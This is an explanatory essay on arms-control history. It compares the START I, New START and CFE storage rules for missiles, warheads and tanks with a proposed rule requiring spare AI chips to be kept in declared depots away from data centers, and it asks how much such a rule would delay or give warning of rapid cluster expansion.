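# Storage-site rules for AI chips: whether keeping spare accelerators in declared depots would slow the rapid rebuilding of large clusters

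## What counts as a stored missile, and what would count as a stored AI chip?

START I and New START were treaties between Washington and Moscow that limited long-range nuclear weapons. They capped the weapons in service and allowed each side to keep out-of-service missiles only at types of site listed in the treaty, in locations the other side knew about. An agreement on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, could in principle work the same way. It might cap the number of chips in use and specify where spare ones must be stored, so that nobody could quickly put a large reserve into use. Researchers have published proposals for counting and inspecting AI chips, but no treaty regulates where they may be stored.

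The effect of a storage-site rule would depend a good deal on what counts as "stored", and for missiles that was less obvious than it sounds.

### A missile leaves its silo

A ballistic missile is a rocket that carries a weapon. Its launcher is whatever holds and fires it, which may be a concrete silo, a heavy truck or a tube in a submarine. The warhead is the explosive at the front end. One missile can carry several warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle that protects it from the heat of coming back through the atmosphere. (Bombers complicate the picture. New START counted each deployed bomber as a single warhead, however many it could carry.)

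Under New START, a missile was deployed if it sat in or on a deployed launcher, and a launcher was deployed if it contained a missile. Test and training launchers were exceptions. New Paradigms Forum complained in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, a critical commentary on the treaty, that the definitions of "deployed" missile and "non-deployed" launcher were circular. Those two definitions are circular on their own, but the definition of a deployed launcher breaks the circle because it depends only on whether there is a missile inside.

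Suppose a crew lifts a Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, out of its silo for maintenance. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the missile and the silo both become non-deployed, and the owner has five days to notify the other side, which leads to a change in the treaty's shared database. The count of deployed missiles and bombers drops by one. The missile's warheads also leave the warhead count, because a missile's warheads count only while it is deployed. The missile no longer counts toward any limit, though the silo still counts toward a separate limit on launchers, which includes empty ones. These changes reverse when the crew puts the missile back.

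Under START I, according to the copy of the treaty hosted by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor, a land-based missile that had left its silo but stayed at the base still counted as if it were inside, as long as no replacement was in the silo. The *START Treaty Definitions Annex* accordingly defined a deployed missile as one that a launcher contained or was "considered to" contain. New START's negotiators dropped this rule. According to a State Department fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, the newer treaty counted a launcher as deployed only if it actually had a missile in it. So such a missile, sitting on a maintenance stand, was deployed under START I and non-deployed under New START. Anyone drafting a rule for chips would similarly have to decide whether a processor on a repair bench counts as deployed.

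A country can return stored weapons to service in two main ways. Reload means putting a stored missile into a launcher that has fired or been unloaded. Upload means adding stored warheads to missiles or bombers already in service, which requires no extra launchers. Either can contribute to breakout, a rapid move beyond a treaty's limits before others can respond.

New START guarded against these unevenly. It put no cap on stored missiles, but it did limit launchers. The treaty allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. A side with the full 700 in service therefore had at most 100 others, some of which would be test launchers or bombers under repair. However many missiles it had in storage, it could not have added more than 100 to its deployed force without first building launchers. New Paradigms Forum objected that the treaty seemed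 to permit unlimited reloads, which is a fair reading of the text on missiles but leaves out the launcher limit. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* also makes the argument about launchers, and notes that the parties banned systems for "rapid reload". Neither treaty tracked or limited a warhead once it had come off a deployed launcher, so upload remained the easier route.

### What the treaties limited, and what is left of them

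The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. It took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). It limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 launchers and bombers. It counted missile warheads by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. New START, between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Both sides met these limits by February 2018.

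New START has since lapsed. Its first ten years ended in February 2021, and the two governments then used the single five-year extension the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the central limits, and the United States said it would do the same. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing those limits for a year after the treaty ended. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Washington had not formally replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Donald Trump called for a replacement treaty the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026).

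The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) said the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty. Six days after the treaty expired, the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, but there are no inspections to verify this.

Little has happened since to replace the treaty. On November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in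 the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format. On December 5, Lavrov doubted that returning to the lapsed agreements would be useful and wanted a fresh assessment that included the British and French arsenals, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

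As of early December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic forces, and the storage rules are a precedent that neither country is obliged to follow. This makes what the two countries hold in storage more important. Liang quotes Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, as saying in February that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president so directed. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned a Senate committee the same month that if the United States began a race to deploy stored warheads, Russia could pull ahead.

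### From a chip to a cluster

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This speed is one H100-equivalent, a unit for comparing stocks of different chips. The A100, Nvidia's previous generation, performs about 312 trillion, a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

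Accelerators usually work in groups. Eight H100s typically share a server, a metal box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers stack in a tall cabinet called a rack, and some newer designs wire 72 accelerators together in a single rack. A cluster is a large number of racks on one fast network, so that thousands of chips can work on the same job.

Running AI chips places heavy demands on a building. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so 100,000 H100s would need about 125 megawatts, excluding cooling. A powered slot is a place in a data center with the electricity, cooling and network connection that one chip needs to run. A chip on a shelf has none of these, so it cannot compute. Electricity alone would not help much, because an accelerator without cooling soon overheats and shuts itself off. With electricity and cooling but no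 network, a chip could do small jobs by itself, but it could not help train a large model, because that requires chips to exchange partial results constantly.

The powered slot is therefore to a chip roughly what the launcher is to a missile. But reload has no real counterpart in a data center, because a chip can run for years while a missile can be flown only once. Replacing a dead chip comes closest, but that only restores lost capacity. Upload has a closer counterpart, which is installing stored chips in a data center.

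New START's test for a deployed launcher also offers a sensible starting point for classifying chips that are switched off. A silo containing a missile counted as deployed, whether or not the missile was ready to fire. By the same test, a chip in a powered slot counts as installed even when it is switched off. Otherwise an operator could reclassify half a cluster as stored with a few commands. A rack in the hall that is still waiting for its power connection is harder to classify. It has no powered slot, so it counts as stored, although an electrician may need only one visit to get it running.

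### Chips that are not installed

Uninstalled chips fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in why they are idle and in how soon they could run.

Operators keep repair spares close by because accelerators fail, and one broken chip can hold up a job running on thousands of others. They could install the spares very quickly, but each one normally replaces a removed chip, so total capacity stays the same.

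Staged inventory should worry a treaty negotiator more than any other kind. It consists of chips that have arrived but have not been installed, often because the powered slots are not ready. These chips tend to be new, may come as complete servers or racks, and are often at or near the building they are meant for. Once the slots are ready, a whole block of them can start up at about the same time.

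Retired chips are taken out of service because newer models do more work for the same electricity. Most of them still function. If they were A100s, a warehouse of 100,000 would hold about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which is a significant amount of computing power. But they need powered slots like any other chip, and an owner short of slots would rather fill them with newer chips.

That leaves chips in transit from a factory, between sites, or to and from a repair shop. Some chips will always be moving for legitimate reasons, so a storage rule has to allow for them, but it also has to prevent owners from labeling chips "in transit" indefinitely. New START addressed the same problem with missiles by limiting each transit to 30 days.

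### The depot rule

A cap on installed chips could be close to meaningless on its own. Under an agreement that lets a company run 100,000 H100-equivalents, the company could comply while keeping another 100,000 in crates in the next building, beside a hall of empty powered slots. Inspectors would find it within its limit until the day it unpacked the crates. A training run of 10^26 operations would take the permitted cluster about 29 days if the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed. With the crated chips installed as well, it would take about 15 days.

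The depot rule is meant to close that gap by requiring states and companies to keep stored chips only at declared storage sites away from data centers. The one exception is an on-site allowance, a small number of spare chips that each data center may hold for repairs.

The rule does not limit how many chips anyone may own, much as New START monitored stored missiles without capping them. It might delay the rebuilding of a cluster, since the chips would have to be transported before anyone could install them. It might also provide warning time, the interval between detecting a violation and the violator gaining an advantage from it.

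A depot rule can add much more warning time than delay, as some made-up figures show. Suppose installing the extra 100,000 chips takes 30 days when they are stored next door, and outsiders notice only on day 25, when the site's power use jumps. They have five days of warning. If the chips are instead in a depot two days' drive away, and inspectors see the trucks leave on day 1, the cluster is ready on day 32. The delay is only two days, but the warning time rises from five days to 31. If the inspectors miss the trucks, the rule adds only the two-day delay.

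The example also assumes a hall of empty powered slots. Without that hall, the chips crated next door would be hardly closer to use than chips in a depot, because the owner would first have to find the electricity and build the slots. New START's negotiators faced a similar situation when they limited launchers but left stored missiles uncapped.

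## Where did START and New START allow stored missiles and launchers to be kept?

Almost two decades earlier, START I did cap some kinds of stored missile, and it restricted where each side could keep nearly all its stored missiles. Most of these rules are in Article IV. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains them clause by clause. It gives only the American view, and the Soviet side may have accepted some clauses for other reasons, but it is fairly candid about which rules did little.

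The negotiators mainly wanted to keep spare missiles and loading equipment far from the launchers, so that reloading would take longer, and to have only a few dozen storage sites, so that a limited number of inspections could cover them.

### A closed list of sites

Article IV allowed each side to keep non-deployed missiles at ten types of site: maintenance facilities at land-based missile bases, submarine bases, sites for loading missiles onto mobile launchers, sites for loading them onto submarines, factories, repair plants, storage depots, sites for converting or destroying missiles, test ranges, and space-launch sites. A non-deployed missile could be outside these sites only while in transit between them or being moved within a silo base.

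A closed list of permitted locations makes cheating easier to prove. If a satellite photographs a missile outside an unlisted warehouse, the location is already a violation, so the other side doesn't need to work out what the owner meant to do with it. In their commentary on START I, American officials said the general purpose of the location rules was to improve verification.

The same reasoning applied to parts. Article IV confined first-stage solid rocket motors for mobile missiles to specified factories, stores and test sites, so that neither side could assemble missiles in secret. Keeping even one such motor elsewhere would have violated the treaty.

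A similar list named nine types of site where empty mobile launchers, the trucks and railcars that carry and fire missiles, could be kept. An empty silo, by contrast, stays where it is and can take a missile again at any time. START I therefore counted a deployed silo as full whether or not it held a missile, so emptying it did not lower the owner's count.

The list did not cover missile types that a side had withdrawn from service altogether, unless they were mobile. The rules were stricter for prototypes, which neither side could keep at a submarine base or at a land base's maintenance facility because they might look like a secret deployment there.

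### Spares at the base

Either side could lawfully keep spare missiles at an operating base, close to the launchers. Article IV limited the number of spare land-based missiles that could be kept this way, but set no numerical limit for submarine bases.

A base for mobile missiles could hold at most two non-deployed missiles of each type assigned to it. It could also hold two empty launchers of each type, but the owner had to store them separately from the missiles. According to the American commentary, the separation made it harder to add launchers and missiles to the deployed force quickly and ensured that the spare launchers were out of service.

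For each type of missile, a silo base could keep either two spares and six sets of emplacement equipment, or four spares and two sets. Emplacement equipment is the gear for loading a missile into a silo. American officials wrote that the options accommodated existing Soviet practice, and that the United States normally kept only two spares of a type at a base. Reloading a silo requires both a missile and this equipment, so a shortage of either slows the work.

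The two options are more similar than they look. Consider an imaginary base with 150 silos and one type of missile, where each set of gear loads one silo at a time. With two spares and six sets, crews could refill two silos at once and would then run out of missiles. With four spares and two sets, they could refill two silos, then two more. Either way, the base could refill no more than 3 percent of its silos from its own stock. A missile removed from its silo for repair did not count toward the limit on spares, because START I still counted it as deployed.

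Mobile launchers depend on transporter-loaders, vehicles that bring new missiles to the launchers and load them. Each side could have up to 30, with no more than two per missile type in any one deployment area or test range. Article V allowed them only for road-mobile missiles with a single warhead. These limits were also meant to slow reloading after the launchers had fired.

Each side could also keep no more than 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, of which at most 125 could be for rail launchers. According to the commentary, the 250 limit was the only provision in START I that could force either country to destroy a missile. START I had no overall cap on stored silo or submarine missiles, so a country with too many in service could take the surplus out of service and store it indefinitely. The 250 limit did not cover retired mobile missiles with a single warhead, which in practice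 meant the Soviet SS-25, if the Soviet Union ever retired it.

Empty mobile launchers had a separate limit of 110, of which at most 18 could be for rail. Together the two limits roughly capped breakout with mobile missiles. A country at both limits, with 250 stored missiles and 110 spare launchers, could have made at most 110 more missiles ready to fire, about 7 percent of the 1,600 missiles and bombers that START I allowed. The other 140 would have been useful only as reloads.

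Article IV also limited missiles at test ranges and space-launch sites. Each side could have up to 35 missiles at its test ranges, falling to 25 after seven years, because a larger number could have served as a reserve for the deployed force. Each side could have up to five space-launch sites with 20 launchers in total, and no site could hold more missiles than launchers. These space-launch rules were partly a response to the absence of inspections.

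### One hundred kilometers

Article IV also required depots, repair plants, factories and loading sites for a given type of land-based missile to be at least 100 kilometers from the silo bases, rail bases and road-mobile deployment areas for that type. American officials described most of these distance rules as a way to hinder rapid reloading by separating spare missiles from launchers.

Article V of START I banned rapid reload, which the treaty defined as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours, or a mobile launcher in less than four, after a missile had left it. The article also banned producing, testing or deploying systems for rapid reload.

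A truck averaging 40 kilometers an hour would cover the 100 kilometers in two and a half hours. A crew trying to refill a silo within 12 hours would still have nine and a half left. A crew trying to reload a mobile launcher within four hours would have an hour and a half left, or more if the launcher drove out to meet the truck, since they could meet after an hour and a quarter. These rough figures ignore preparation at the depot, but they suggest that distance alone did little to prevent a quick silo reload, and that the limits on spares and loading gear at the base mattered more. A longer journey does give satellites more opportunity to see a convoy.

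For existing depots, the distance rule applied separately to each missile type, so a depot for one type could stand next to launchers for another. This was reasonable because Article V also required that launchers be unable to fire other types without conversion. The rule was stricter for new depots: a new site for silo-based missiles had to be at least 100 kilometers from every silo base, whatever missiles that base used.

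Test ranges and space-launch sites also had to be at least 100 kilometers from missile bases. Otherwise, according to the commentary on START I, missiles at those sites could have undercut the limits on spares at the bases. Training sites had to be kept away from test ranges for a similar reason. Each side could have up to 40 empty mobile launchers at training sites and a few dozen missiles at test ranges, and the negotiators did not want the launchers and missiles close together.

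The negotiators exempted several places that already broke the rule. Two Soviet depots, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, could stay less than 100 kilometers from deployment areas for the same type of missile. The training site at Plesetsk, which was close to a test range, was also exempt. Either side could also convert old intermediate-range missile stores, even near a silo base, as long as they then held types not assigned to that base.

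The treaty also required storage areas for bombers' nuclear weapons to be 100 kilometers from certain air bases, including those for bombers with non-nuclear weapons. This rule seems to have been included mainly for symmetry. American officials wrote that the Soviet side had insisted on it as a parallel to the missile rules, that it had little practical effect, and that the treaty had no specific means of verifying it.

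None of these distances applied to depots for submarine missiles.

### Few enough sites to inspect

Each side could have at most 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles, well above the ten or fewer that each had in September 1990. The limit existed because each side had only a fixed quota of inspections. According to the commentary, such a quota could give no confidence in the limits on stored missiles if the other side could declare as many sites as it liked.

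An owner could weaken the inspections by opening more depots, even if it declared them all. Suppose inspectors can visit ten randomly chosen depots a year, and one declared depot holds undeclared missiles. If there are ten depots, the inspectors will reach the right one within the year. With 50, they have a 20 percent chance each year and about a 67 percent chance over five years. With 500, the chance over five years is only about 10 percent.

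The limit on submarines in dry dock had a similar purpose. These submarines were exempt from the inspections that counted reentry vehicles, so each side could keep no more than two in dry dock near each of its submarine bases. Without that limit, a side could have avoided inspections by keeping a large part of its fleet in dock.

Missiles could also have escaped inspection while in transit. START I limited each one-way journey between permitted sites to 30 days. Without some limit, a country could have kept missiles in a railcar indefinitely, using it as an unlisted depot. The commentary gives no reason for choosing 30 days, which is generous for a trip within one country.

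### What New START kept

New START kept START's list of sites and its 30-day transit limit but dropped most of its other storage rules. Article IV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists the same ten types of site for non-deployed missiles. It sets no minimum distance between those sites and the launchers, and no limit on how many spares a base may hold.

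| Rule | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sites for stored missiles | Ten listed types | The same ten types |
| Spares at a mobile-missile base | Two of each type | No limit |
| Spares at a silo base | Two of each type with six sets of loading gear, or four with two sets | No limit |
| All stored missiles for mobile launchers | 250 | No limit |
| All stored silo and submarine missiles | No overall limit | No limit |
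| Empty launchers | 110 mobile launchers; an empty deployed silo counted as full | Counted within the 800 launchers and bombers |
| Storage and repair sites | 50 | No limit |
| Minimum distance from launchers | 100 km for most sites holding land-based missiles | None in Article IV |
| Time in transit | 30 days | 30 days |
| Rapid reload | Banned, with limits of 12 hours (silo) and 4 hours (mobile) | Parties agreed that neither should pursue systems for it; no definition |

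New START also loosened the rules for empty launchers. START I required a spare mobile launcher at a base to be kept in the maintenance facility, while New START allowed it anywhere on the base.

In exchange, New START capped launchers and bombers at 800. The outline that the two presidents agreed on in July 2009 had only two central limits, one on warheads and one on the missiles and bombers that deliver them. Negotiators added the third during the talks to restrict how many empty launchers and idle bombers either side could bring into service in a breakout, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

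New START's ceiling was simpler than START I's rules but proportionally no tighter. It allowed 100 launchers and bombers beyond the 700 in service, or 14 percent more, while START I's spare mobile launchers came to about 7 percent of its limit. The comparison is rough because New START's figure includes test launchers and bombers under repair, some of which START I limited separately.

In one unusual case, New START counted stored equipment as deployed. The United States kept nuclear bombers awaiting conversion or destruction at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, and they counted as deployed until that work was complete. Some were sealed against dust and sunlight. Russian inspectors could put tamper-proof seals on the weapons bays of these bombers and check the seals on later visits.

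New START also barred each country from keeping missiles or launchers at sites it had removed from the list, except in transit, and the other country could still inspect those sites to check.

### Stored missiles at operating bases

New START required non-deployed missiles to be kept at specified facilities, and its list of these included submarine bases and maintenance facilities. The Arms Control Association's summary overstates the rule by saying that the facilities had to be "away from deployment sites".

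New START's Protocol defines a land-based missile base as an area that includes a maintenance facility. A spare missile kept in that facility could therefore be on the same base as the silos or mobile launchers it was meant for. Article XI accounted for this by letting inspectors visit missile and submarine bases to check the declared numbers of both deployed and non-deployed weapons.

START I also allowed some spares at bases. Its 100-kilometer rule covered depots and factories for land-based missiles, but Article IV let each land base keep a few spares on site and submarine bases hold any number. A rule banning all spare chips from data centers would be stricter than either treaty, while one allowing a few on site would resemble START I.

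### The case against unlimited reloads

Christopher Ford, an American arms-control specialist, objected to the looser rules on his website, New Paradigms Forum, less than three weeks after the two presidents signed New START. His objection is the best known, or at least the most detailed. He was most worried about mobile missiles, which Russia was building as fast as it could and the United States did not have.

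Ford imagined a Russian truck launcher followed by another vehicle carrying spare missiles already fitted with nuclear warheads. He acknowledged that the launcher would count toward the limit of 800, but the treaty would not limit the spare missiles or their warheads. The crew could fire, reload and fire again. The ceiling on launchers guards well against a sudden jump in the number of missiles ready to fire at once, but does much less to prevent launchers from being reloaded and fired again.

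He was less concerned about silos. He noted that Soviet planners had prepared to decontaminate and reload silos over several days during a long nuclear war, but that both sides know where the silos are and refilling them during such a war would be very difficult. A mobile launcher is harder to find, so the other side might not know that it had been reloaded.

Ford also thought that New START might not cover rail launchers at all. The treaty's definition of a mobile launcher included the self-propelled vehicle that carries it, but a railcar needs a locomotive to move. On his reading, a country could keep any number of empty rail launchers near any number of stored missiles, then combine them within hours. He was unsure of this reading and invited the Obama administration to correct him.

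He did not discuss the Fifth Agreed Statement in New START's Protocol. The two sides agreed there that producing, testing or deploying systems designed for rapid reload was unwarranted and that neither should pursue them. A special vehicle for reloading launchers in the field would have gone against that statement, but an ordinary stockpile of spare missiles would not.

The statement was in some ways weaker than START I's ban. It didn't define rapid reload, although American officials took it to mean roughly the same 12-hour and four-hour limits. It said that systems for rapid reload "should not be pursued", which is softer than START I's undertaking, and it didn't cover the act of rapid reload, which START I had also banned. But it did cover submarine launchers, which START I's definition had left out.

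New START dropped START I's limit of 250 mobile missiles in storage. The change was smaller for silo and submarine missiles, because START I had never capped the total number stored. But START I had limited the spare missiles at silo bases and the equipment for loading them, and New START dropped those limits too.

Whether the looser rules were dangerous depends mainly on whether anyone would try to reload launchers during a nuclear war. According to the commentary on New START, both sides considered rapid reload unlikely, so they could accept a broad statement in place of detailed rules. If they misjudged how the two militaries would behave, the missing limits mattered more.

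American officials and supporters of the treaty gave other reasons for accepting simpler rules. The two presidents had asked for verification that was simpler and cheaper than START I's. New START also relied on tracking individual missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that each missile carried a unique identifier and that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. These measures let inspectors check that stored missiles had not joined the deployed force. The association also argues that stored missiles mattered less once the treaty limited the launchers that could fire them.

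Another reason was that American officials regarded mobile missiles in the field as stabilizing. These missiles would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so their owner would feel less pressure to fire first. New START therefore did not limit where deployed mobile launchers could go. But this argument for letting launchers move does not explain why their spare missiles should be unlimited.

When Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev set out their goals for New START in London in April 2009, their statement indicated that the treaty would not cover non-deployed stockpiles of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States wanted to address those in later negotiations. The decision bears more directly on stored warheads than on the missiles that carry them, but it meant the negotiators did not set out to limit everything in storage.

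The American commentary on New START's Article IV gives no specific reason for dropping the 100-kilometer rule. The rule was meant to hinder rapid reload, so it had little use once both sides considered rapid reload unlikely. The list of permitted sites and the transit limit probably survived because the list still helped inspectors and would have been easy to evade without the limit.

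## Have storage rules slowed rearmament in practice?

START I's negotiators expected distance to slow the reloading of launchers, and a depot rule for AI chips would rest partly on the same expectation. Only a war between the superpowers would have tested it, and none happened. Three other cases come fairly close to a test: the warheads that the United States and Russia hold in reserve, the tanks and guns put into storage in Europe under a 1990 treaty, and the centrifuges that Iran stored under its 2015 nuclear deal.

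Distance seems to explain very little of the delay for warheads and centrifuges. It probably mattered more for the tanks, because the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of heavy weapons beyond the Ural Mountains.

### Warheads in reserve

The START treaties restricted where each side could keep stored missiles, but put few limits on where it could keep the warheads removed from them. Upload (putting those warheads back on missiles) is therefore useful mainly as a baseline. It suggests how fast a country could rearm from storage with almost no storage rules.

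Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that the United States could go from about 1,770 deployed warheads to as many as 3,500 within a few years. Bombers would be quickest. About 300 of their 780 weapons are at bomber bases, and most of the rest are in an underground complex in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Special trucks could bring the other 480 to the bases within weeks. The submarine fleet could add about 950 warheads in roughly six months, and land-based missiles could add another 400, though that would probably take several years.

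Groups with different politics agree on this order. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favors upload, gives months for submarine missiles and three to four years for the land-based Minuteman. The Federation of American Scientists, which warns against an arms race, gives days or weeks for bombers and many months for submarines in *The Aftermath*, written as New START expired, and also puts the silos last. The figure for silos is less settled than the order. The Federation's earlier *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* gave months for uploading missiles, though it noted that the land-based ones would be complicated. All of these are outsiders' estimates rather than records of a full-scale upload.

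Less is known about Russia. Knox assumes a similar timetable there and about 1,114 extra warheads, but notes that some analysts think Russia could add thousands.

The submarine figure is six months because each submarine has to return to port in turn, and it has almost nothing to do with how far the warheads are from the boats. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) ranks Washington State second among the states for nuclear weapons, and the Pacific submarines and their weapons facility are both there, so many of the warheads are presumably a short drive from the pier. Fourteen submarines in six months is about one every two weeks, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes that two of the 14 are in overhaul. The six months is partly a choice, because the navy could call more submarines home at once if it accepted having fewer at sea, where they are hard to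 find.

The owner might also choose not to fill every warhead space on its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the submarine force could in theory add 800 to 900 warheads, but considers 400 to 500 more realistic. A fully loaded missile gives war planners less flexibility because it could not be used against a small set of targets.

Labor and equipment limit how quickly warheads can be added to missiles in silos. About half of the 400 deployed land-based missiles can carry three warheads instead of one, and the 400 extra warheads would go on these. Uploading 200 missiles in three to four years means finishing one every five to seven days. Knox attributes the slow pace to infrastructure and workforce problems, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a modernization program already behind schedule needs the same people and money.

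The most telling estimate is for the 50 empty missile silos that the United States keeps in working order. The federation expects refilling them to take several years, even though New START had no minimum distance between stored missiles and silos. Adding launch capacity is also slow. To comply with New START, the navy disabled four launch tubes on each submarine, or 56 in all. Congress has provided $62 million toward reopening them, which the federation expects to take several months, if not years.

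Bombers are the one part of the force for which distance might account for a noticeable share of the delay. The base at Minot, North Dakota, is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Albuquerque by road, or about 33 hours of driving at 60 kilometers an hour. That is a small part of "weeks". But distance counts for more when trucks are scarce, because each truck has to make the journey repeatedly. Suppose a convoy carries 20 weapons and needs five days for a round trip, including loading and rest. Moving 480 weapons takes 24 trips, which is 120 days with one convoy and 20 days with six. (The convoy figures are invented, as the real ones are not public.)

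### Tanks behind a fence

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did have a storage rule, and a detailed one. Sixteen NATO states and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. Each alliance could keep a certain number of tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery pieces there, but only a smaller number in active units. Any others had to be in "designated permanent storage sites". The treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists gives these limits for each alliance:

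| Equipment | Total allowed | Allowed in active units | In storage, for an alliance at both limits | Most that could be out of storage at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 3,500 | 550 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

An alliance at all these limits would have had 9,200 of its 70,000 weapons in storage, or about 13 percent. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), a report recommending that the Senate approve the treaty, puts the share at roughly 20 percent, which is too high for every category.

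Each storage site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates. The owner had to declare the site's coordinates and contents. Only guards, site staff and mechanics could be stationed inside, and the treaty banned firing ranges and training areas. On paper, the rule was largely self-enforcing, because equipment stored anywhere else, such as spare tanks in an ordinary army shed, counted toward the owner's limit for active units.

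Removing equipment was slow by design. The owner had to give 42 days' notice, stating the dates, destination and intended use, and had to return the equipment within another 42 days unless it was at a factory for rebuilding. An owner could remove items for repair or modification without notice, but only up to 10 percent of each category at a site or ten items, whichever was less. An alliance that obeyed these rules could never have had more than about a sixth of its 3,500 stored tanks outside for exercises or other purposes, apart from the few under repair.

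The negotiators relied on separating weapons from their crews and on advance notice, rather than on distance. An official American commentary on the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, says the storage rules were meant to protect large American stocks in Germany and to lower the combat readiness of active forces, which would make a surprise attack harder. It also notes that a storage site could stand right next to an active unit.

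That left a weakness, which the Senate committee described in *Soviet Force Reductions*, a chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. A unit could have all its soldiers, trucks and radios but no tanks or guns of its own, and be based near a storage site. It would not be subject to routine inspection, because it held nothing that the treaty limited, but it could still draw tanks from the site for training. The committee worried that such units could contribute to a breakout, and with good reason, because they could have rearmed by doing little more than taking weapons out of storage.

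The American stocks in Germany followed much the same idea. The army kept them in complete sets, each matched to a particular unit, so that soldiers could fly in and collect their equipment. This kind of storage speeds up reinforcement because the slow part, shipping the tanks across the Atlantic, is already done.

The rule was never tested against the danger it was written for, a large surprise attack on Western Europe. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect, and the Senate committee considered that threat to be over. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023. The negotiators' hopes for the rule and the committee's worries about units near storage sites were both predictions.

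### Beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union moved a much larger stockpile east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits did not apply. Between January 1989 and the signing in November 1990, it moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces there, according to its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). It had given 20,800 of these weapons to units in the east and put 29,500 into storage. Another 7,000 artillery pieces were for replacement and repair.

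The 29,500 alone were more than three times the number that either alliance would have had in the treaty's fenced sites. The move was legal because it came before the signing. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee gives several reasons, including unilateral Soviet cuts, the withdrawal from Eastern Europe and a wish to avoid destroying the equipment.

NATO governments protested, and in June 1991 Moscow made political promises not to use the stored weapons to create a strategic reserve or keep them in a way that allowed a rapid return. In particular, it would not store them in sets for military formations, and would keep tanks, armored vehicles and artillery apart, the reverse of the American system in Germany. To use the weapons, Soviet planners would first have had to sort them, match them to soldiers and train whole divisions.

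The pace of the original move roughly indicates how long the weapons would have taken to return. Over the whole period, the Soviet Union moved about 83 items a day. At that rate, returning the 29,500 in storage would have taken almost a year. But the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, a critical paper written shortly before the signing, said that the equipment had apparently moved in the previous few months. If "a few" means six, the rate was more than 300 items a day and the return would have taken about three months. A government preparing for war might have moved faster, since it could have given military trains priority.

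According to the committee, General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought that mobilizing and training Soviet forces with these stocks would also take months, before any preparation for an attack. He called organizing the equipment into units a "hard task". Transport and training may each have taken months, but they could have overlapped, because the first divisions could start training while later trains were still on the way. Adding the two together would therefore overstate the delay.

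The committee also considered how large a violation would have to be to matter, and took 20,000 illegal items, enough to equip some 25 divisions, as an example of a large one. The stockpile beyond the Urals exceeded that on paper, but the committee thought scattered tanks mattered much less than the same number organized into divisions with trained crews, which is why the promise about sets was worth having.

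American intelligence agencies saw the move but could not keep an accurate count. Richard Kerr, deputy director of the CIA, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1991 that the withdrawals became so fast in 1990 that analysts could no longer identify every unit the equipment was leaving. "We essentially lost our place," he said at the hearing, published as *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1991). The committee estimated that about 3,000 items Moscow had left out of its declaration may still have been west of the Urals when the treaty was signed.

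Kerr thought the treaty's inspections would have allowed much more precise tracking had they been in force. He was also highly confident of detecting a large buildup before it could sustain an attack on Central Europe. These claims are compatible because satellites can more easily detect that thousands of tanks are moving than establish whether there are 16,000 or 19,000 of them.

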